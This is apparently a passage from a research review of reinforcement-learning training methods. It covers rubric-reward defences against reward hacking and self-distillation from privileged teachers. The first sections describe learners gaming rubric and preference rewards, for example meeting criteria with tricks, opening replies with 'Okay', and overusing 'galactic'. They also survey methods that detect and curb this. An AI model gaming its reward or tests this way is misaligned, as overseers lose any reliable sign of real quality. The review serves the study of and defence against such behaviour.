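Rubric Dropout is the simplest of the guards. At each training step, it ignores a random part of each rubric, usually 30–50% of the criteria, and grades all the answers in a group on the rest. Suppose two answers lead their group by 0.4, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 0.2 before GRPO rescales them. The first lead is either 0 or 0.4, while the second usually stays between 0.1 and 0.3.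 A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

In tests with an 8B Qwen model, dropout mainly slowed the decline late in training and barely changed the best score. The largest effect was on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, where ignoring half the criteria raised the late average from 50.4 to 57.4. But the run without dropout had reached 67.5 near step 200, so stopping it there would have worked much better than dropout. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one can still reward a trick when the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

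RubricArmor tries to repair a rubric before training begins. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Armor* that accuracy in choosing the better of two answers was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 74.0% with the best rival method and 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a faulty answer.

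Learners trained on these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but never by more than 1.6 points over the best rival. The study did not track gaming during training, so it has only indirect evidence that gaming decreased, namely good results after adjustments for length and style.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds AI-written penalties during training to a main reward that comes from a preference model, not a rubric. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the learner's answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and a judge then checks every answer for the penalized habits. A penalty expires when it no longer applies to any sampled answer.

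Without penalties, about 60% of a counselling model's replies came to begin with "Okay", and nearly all of a story-writing model's stories contained the word "galactic". Penalties raised both the peak scores on outside benchmarks and the scores late in training, so they did more than prevent a decline. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the habits already found did not stop the learner from gaming it, and the learner developed mostly different habits. However, the method can only respond to habits after they appear, because the language model cannot describe them before then.

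Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that requires no judge. They put the rubric in the learner's instructions and have it write answers. They then measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

The gap is negative and approaches zero as the learner starts to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop.

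The table compares the guards by their effect on outside benchmarks. For early stopping, the score is the one at step 250.

| Guard | Benchmark | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge instead of weak | HealthBench | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Early stopping with the weak judge | HealthBench | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| Rubric Dropout, half the criteria | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Rubric Dropout, half the criteria | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 57.4 |
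| RubricArmor, 7B Qwen learner | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Adversary added to adapting rubrics | HealthBench Professional | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| Evolving penalties | MindEval (counselling) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Evolving penalties | EQ-Bench (creative writing) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Only the first two rows use the same learner, baseline and benchmark. In that comparison, the stronger judge helped nearly three times as much as early stopping, but it costs more to run and did not prevent the long, less accurate answers. Dropout and early stopping cost little, but they cannot supply a missing criterion. Repairs and penalties can supply one if an attacker or a monitoring model detects what is missing.

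The experiments with the gap also showed that little of the rubric's content reached the learner through the reward. The panel gave the untrained medical model a score of 0.75 when the model had the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

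## Teachers that see the answer or the error message

Several methods train a model to respond as it would if its prompt contained extra information, even when it doesn't. This information may be a rubric, an error report, a critique or the full solution. Researchers call it privileged because the teacher sees it but the learner won't have it when deployed.

The teacher is often a copy of the learner with a longer prompt. Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities for each next token, and with such a teacher it is called self-distillation.

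### Re-scoring an answer after an error report

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., January 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The learner writes a program, and the test environment returns feedback, such as a division-by-zero error with the line where it happened and the input that caused it. If another attempt in the same group succeeded, the feedback can also include that program. A copy of the learner with the feedback in its prompt then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the original answer. The copy generates no new text, so this step adds little to the training time.

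Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = sum over positions of KL(learner's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

The KL divergence is the average of log(learner's probability / teacher's probability), weighted by the learner's probabilities. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. The update changes the learner and treats the teacher as fixed. It works out to a policy gradient in which every possible token has its own advantage:

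advantage = log(teacher's probability / learner's probability)

In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It used "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the learner's mainly at the few tokens that made the range include n. The probabilities in the table are invented for this case, and so is the group's pass rate of one quarter.

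| Token | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "range", written | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "+", written | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.4 | −0.25 |
| ")" in place of "+", not written | 0.35 | 0.95 | +1.0 | none |

GRPO penalizes every token in the program equally, while SDPO penalizes the mistake and raises the probability of the right token, which the learner never wrote. SDPO would still give nonzero advantages if every attempt had failed, whereas GRPO's would all be zero.

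### What SDPO achieved

Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The researchers evaluated the model on the same problems it trained on, using tests held back from training. This makes the comparison with GRPO fair, but not the comparison with the 40.5% they cite for Claude Sonnet 4, which had not been trained on these problems in the same way.

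Part of the gain came from the feedback itself and part from giving each token its own advantage. When the researchers averaged the token advantages over each answer, the learner still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

They also varied what the teacher saw. The middle column shows how often the teacher solved the problems itself before training, and the last column shows the learner's accuracy by step 60.

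| Feedback | Teacher's accuracy | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error report | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Successful attempt by the learner | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error reports alone did no better than GRPO, although GRPO's 41.2% came after slightly longer training. Showing the teacher the original attempt as well hurt performance because the teacher tended to repeat it. The teacher's program produced the same output as the failed attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the teacher didn't see that attempt.

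SDPO depends on a model's ability to use feedback in its prompt, which improves with size. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a mixture of 90% GRPO advantage and 10% SDPO advantage worked much better than SDPO alone.

SDPO can also work without error reports, using only the learner's successful attempts. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% against 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long. For single problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO with error reports found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

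### Learning from the revised answer

The teacher can also write a new answer for the learner to imitate. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that receive a judge's critique during training but have to answer without one afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the attempts before and after the critique mostly improved the second attempt, because the model learned to use critiques rather than to answer well without them.

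Song and colleagues' first method trains the model to write the revised answer from the original prompt alone. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after a critique. Comparing each revision's score with the average score of the revisions would give every revision an advantage of zero. They compare it with the average score of the first attempts instead, so each revision has an advantage of 0.75. In theory, they should also correct for the revisions having come from a different prompt, but this correction made training so noisy that leaving it out worked better.

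Their second method trains the model to predict the critique as well, so that it can criticize its own answers when it is used without a judge. Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

Imitating a revision requires generating it, whereas SDPO only re-scores the old answer. When Hübotter and colleagues trained the learner to imitate the teacher's successful programs, it reached 42.7% accuracy with twice as many generated answers as SDPO, which reached 48.8%. This version used ordinary imitation and a teacher that didn't change during training, so it doesn't test Song and colleagues' method.

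*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps feedback as text instead of compressing it into a number. An evaluator compares a new version of a prompt, program or molecule with the best one so far and explains its preference. A language model then uses the accumulated explanations to write the next version. This improves the text being edited but not the model, whose parameters don't change.

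### Rewarding explanations that a learner can follow

A solution in the prompt can also make it easier to train the teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), Cetin, Zhao and Tang gave a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and the solution, and rewarded it for writing explanations that connect them. The teacher never has to find the answer, so even a problem it can't solve provides a signal. In outline, its reward is

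how well the learner predicts the solution after the explanation − λ × how far the explanation depends on having seen the solution

The first term raises the reward when the learner, after reading the question and the explanation, gives the solution's tokens a high probability. With this term alone, the teacher could write the solution into the explanation. The second term compares the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation with those of a learner that has seen only the question. An abrupt "so the answer is 12,650" has a high probability for the teacher but a low one for the learner, so it lowers the reward. Both terms also give extra weight to the worst single token, so one large leap still lowers the reward when the explanation is long.

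The researchers then trained new models on the explanations. A 7B learner averaged 49.5% on three mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for one trained on edited reasoning from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 for the same 17,000 questions. For a 32B learner, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. These differences are small, and one benchmark has only 30 problems, but the results suggest that a much smaller teacher can match DeepSeek-R1 at producing explanations for training other models.

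### Good solvers that teach badly

Self-distillation usually has no such penalty, and a teacher may solve more problems when its prompt includes the solution but still teach worse. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a 4B Qwen model three kinds of help on 725 competition problems. With each kind, they measured how many problems the model solved in at least one of eight attempts, then used the helped model to train learners that saw only the questions.

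| Teacher's help | Problems the teacher solved | Learner's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the losses are one to three problems. But the teacher's large advantage clearly did not carry over to the learner.

About 3% of tokens accounted for half of the total disagreement between teacher and learner. To find out what the teacher would have written at the points of greatest disagreement, Du and colleagues had it continue from there for up to 16 tokens, with an outline of the solution in its prompt. The continuations contained 64 recognizable signs of a correction and 507 explicit references to the private outline. The strongest part of the signal was therefore often useless to a learner without the outline.

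In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether the gains came from showing the teacher the solution. Their Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which lets them reason at length before answering and can be switched off. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher with thinking on trained a learner with thinking off. In that setup, learners whose teacher saw only the problem ended up ahead of those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4B model and 8.6 for the 8B model. The learners had mostly picked up habits from the teacher's thinking mode.

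When the teacher and learner both used the thinking mode, a teacher without the solution was identical to the learner and taught it nothing, so any effect had to come from the solution. Learners whose teacher saw the solution finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also tested teachers that were given wrong answers. A 1.7B Qwen model that started at 34.0% reached 39.9% when its teacher was given correct answers, and 40.8% or 42.2% when it was given wrong ones. For a 7B OLMo reasoning model, correct and wrong answers lowered accuracy by similar amounts. These teachers were given only a final answer, so the result may not apply to full solutions. Averaged over five models, giving the teacher full solutions worked somewhat better than giving it solutions to unrelated problems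 when training covered only the first 256 tokens of each answer, but the two were nearly equal at 1,024 tokens.

### Does the teacher find the mistake?

Qiu and Agarwal found that teachers given the reference solution missed most errors in partial solutions but recovered from them more often. When asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, these teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of those that contained an error, and the two larger models did worse than they did without the reference. When they continued from a partial solution with an error, they reached a valid solution 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% to 66.0% without the reference. They can do this by ignoring the mistake and solving the problem again from the reference.

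However, training uses the teacher's token probabilities, not its verdicts, and these probabilities might still react to errors. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this on logic puzzles and competition mathematics in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They located the first error in each wrong answer and measured how much seeing the solution changed the teacher's probabilities over the next 20 tokens, compared with correct parts of the same answer. With Qwen3-1.7B on the logic puzzles, the change was 0.17 standard deviations smaller after errors than in correct parts. A larger teacher did little better.

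The researchers argue that finding an error is a search problem, and that a teacher that only scores existing text has no chance to search. So they had a model compare the answer with the solution and write a critique that quotes the wrong sentence and explains the problem. The teacher then scored the answer with this critique in its prompt. With critiques from GPT-5.2, the change after errors was 0.75 standard deviations larger than elsewhere, and the teacher more often preferred words such as "Wait" there. When the learner wrote its own critiques, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations for the 1.7B model and 0.47 for a 32B OLMo model.

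Maniparambil and colleagues found little difference in training between a signal that locates errors and one that doesn't, although the first should teach better. They trained a 7B OLMo model on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO alone scored 50.9%. Adding a teacher with the solution raised this by 5.8 points, and adding critiques raised it by 5.5. The two together reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when the learner wrote its own critiques, so each seems to supply something the other lacks. The experiment was small, but it shows that a signal can be useful without locating errors. The method with the solution also used the correctness reward, which may have helped.

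### How leakage builds up

A learner may also start to act as if it had the privileged information, a problem researchers call leakage. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, quote a trained model that was given only the question but wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation." In their experiment, such mentions of an unseen solution became more common throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

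Yang and colleagues prove that the training loss has two parts:

loss = distance from the teacher's average prediction + information about the next token that only the solution provides

Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, and the reference solution is equally likely to use either. A teacher that has seen the solution is almost certain which method comes next, but a learner that hasn't seen it can do no better than give each method a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The learner can reduce this loss by memorizing which method goes with which problem, but not by reasoning better.

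On average, the second part has no effect on the gradient, but each update uses one particular solution and pushes the learner towards it. Early in training, the useful part of the update is larger than this push. Once the learner is close to the teacher's average, the push makes up most of the update, and Yang and colleagues argue that these pushes accumulate as leakage. The proof doesn't show that this must happen, but leakage did increase in all three versions of self-distillation they tested.

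Leakage can also compound if the teacher is always an exact copy of the current learner, because the teacher picks up the learner's new habits and passes them back more strongly. SDPO therefore uses a teacher that changes slowly. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, training with an exact copy eventually diverged and never exceeded 36.1%, while a slowly changing teacher reached 49.3% and a frozen one 48.8%. They did not measure leakage, so the divergence may have had other causes.

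A model can still collapse when its teacher is frozen. Li and colleagues applied self-distillation with a frozen teacher to a 4B model that had just been trained on written mathematics solutions, and its accuracy fell from 34.7% to 2.0%. Its answers became more than twice as long, and only 3.4% still had the required format.

### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang and colleagues propose letting the teacher influence only the size of an update. In their method, RLSD, the reward for the whole answer decides whether its tokens become more or less likely. The teacher can then scale each token's advantage up or down by at most 20%, so it can't make any token of a failed answer more likely. For the "+" in the earlier example, the learner's probability is 30 times the teacher's, so in a failed answer that token would get the maximum penalty, 1.2 times the usual one.

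The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning about images, starting from an 8B Qwen model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Self-distillation from full solutions | 52.5% |
| SDPO | 52.7% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD's teacher had even less influence than the 20% limit suggests. RLSD gave it half weight at the start and reduced this to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the teacher never changed an advantage by more than 10%. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain the whole gain over GRPO, and the result needs replication.

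### Giving the teacher less, or something better

Another approach is to change the privileged information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copies the learner's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones in the learner's style. A learner whose teacher saw these corrected answers scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher saw the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including where the learner was right, while the corrected answer changed them mainly at the mistakes. The method needs a critic that can find the wrong steps, which is the hard part of the task.

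Du and colleagues instead limit how much of the solution the teacher sees. They divide the solution into checkpoints and show the teacher only those that the learner has reached, plus the next ones that follow from them. Where teacher and learner strongly disagree, the teacher writes a short continuation, and the learner's surprise at it, L, sets the weight of the feedback:

weight = (L / β) × e^(1 − L/β)

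The weight is 1 when L equals the chosen level β, and falls to 0.2 when L is four times as large. Very predictable continuations also get little weight, because the learner can learn little from them. Like the second term in the reward for explanations, this weight penalizes text that makes sense only to someone with the solution. In an audit of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of those with a surprise of 4 or more contained leakage. The trained learner solved 72.5% of problems from four competitions in at least one of eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with ordinary self-distillation.

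A third method, Purified OPSD, estimates what the teacher would predict if it saw the solution but not the problem, and discounts that part of the signal. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with the thinking mode on, it raised learners' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, whereas the standard method lowered it. Showing the teacher the solution can therefore be useful, but the gains were small.

### DistIL's changed objective

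Moving towards a better teacher can make a learner worse, even without leakage. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that this can happen with the KL divergence in SDPO's basic loss. The table gives an example of the kind the paper describes. Its last two columns show the direction of a small idealized update.

| Answer | Reward | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | SDPO's loss | DistIL's loss |
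|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.43 | +0.65 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −1.06 | −0.59 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | +0.63 | −0.06 |

The learner's expected reward is 0.40 and the teacher's is about 0.76. SDPO's loss responds most strongly to the mediocre answer, which the learner gives 60 times as often as the teacher, and moves probability from it to the other two. The bad answer gains more than the good one because the learner already gives it more often. The learner's expected reward therefore falls, even though the teacher gives the bad answer less often than the learner does.

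DistIL uses the cross-entropy, which asks the learner to give high probability to whatever the teacher would choose:

loss = −sum over tokens of teacher's probability × log(learner's probability)

DistIL's update moves each probability straight towards the teacher's, so a small enough step raises the reward whenever the teacher is better on average. The proof assumes that the model can represent such a step and that its answers don't yet lead to different states. This part of DistIL is not entirely new, because earlier self-distillation from solutions used the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which has the same gradient at each token as the cross-entropy when the teacher is fixed.

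DistIL also penalizes a token for later disagreements it leads to. SDPO compares the two models at each position but doesn't account for how an early choice determines which positions the learner reaches. In a two-step example, Agrawal and colleagues prove that this omission can leave a learner with a reward of 1/3 when 2/5 was achievable.

After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, in the same order. The researchers also trained on 738 mathematics problems that a 4B Qwen model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. GRPO learned nothing from them, as expected, while DistIL, whose teacher saw the solutions, did best on most of the mathematics benchmarks. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of the credit for later disagreements.

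### Why the results conflict

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. SDPO beat GRPO on code in two studies, whereas self-distillation from solutions has given mixed results in mathematics. But DistIL's teacher saw solutions to hard mathematics problems and still helped. Also, in Qiu and Agarwal's tests on code, learners trained from solutions improved at first and then declined, much as in mathematics.

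According to Robert and Qader, one study found that privileged information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained to answer directly. A teacher that sees the answer has little need to write "wait" or try another approach, so a reasoning model that imitates it may lose these useful habits. In Li and colleagues' tests with short training answers, the OLMo model that answers directly gained 3.4 points and its reasoning counterpart lost 2.7. Model size has no consistent effect. SDPO's advantage on code grew with model size, but in Li and colleagues' mathematics tests, stronger models generally lost more.

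The kind of feedback probably best explains why the results differ. The clearest successes used error reports, the learner's own correct answers or corrections to its own attempt, all of which stay close to what the learner can already write. A reference solution from another source may take an approach that the learner would never find. Kara and Ersoy's comparison supports this explanation most directly, because it changed the feedback and kept the model and data the same. SDPO's weaker result on images fits less well, because the teacher also saw the learner's own successes there, though these may have been rare because the problems were hard. Robert and Qader, whose review covers work up to August 2026, found no study that compared final answers, full reasoning, plans, rubrics and error feedback on the same models and benchmarks under self-distillation.
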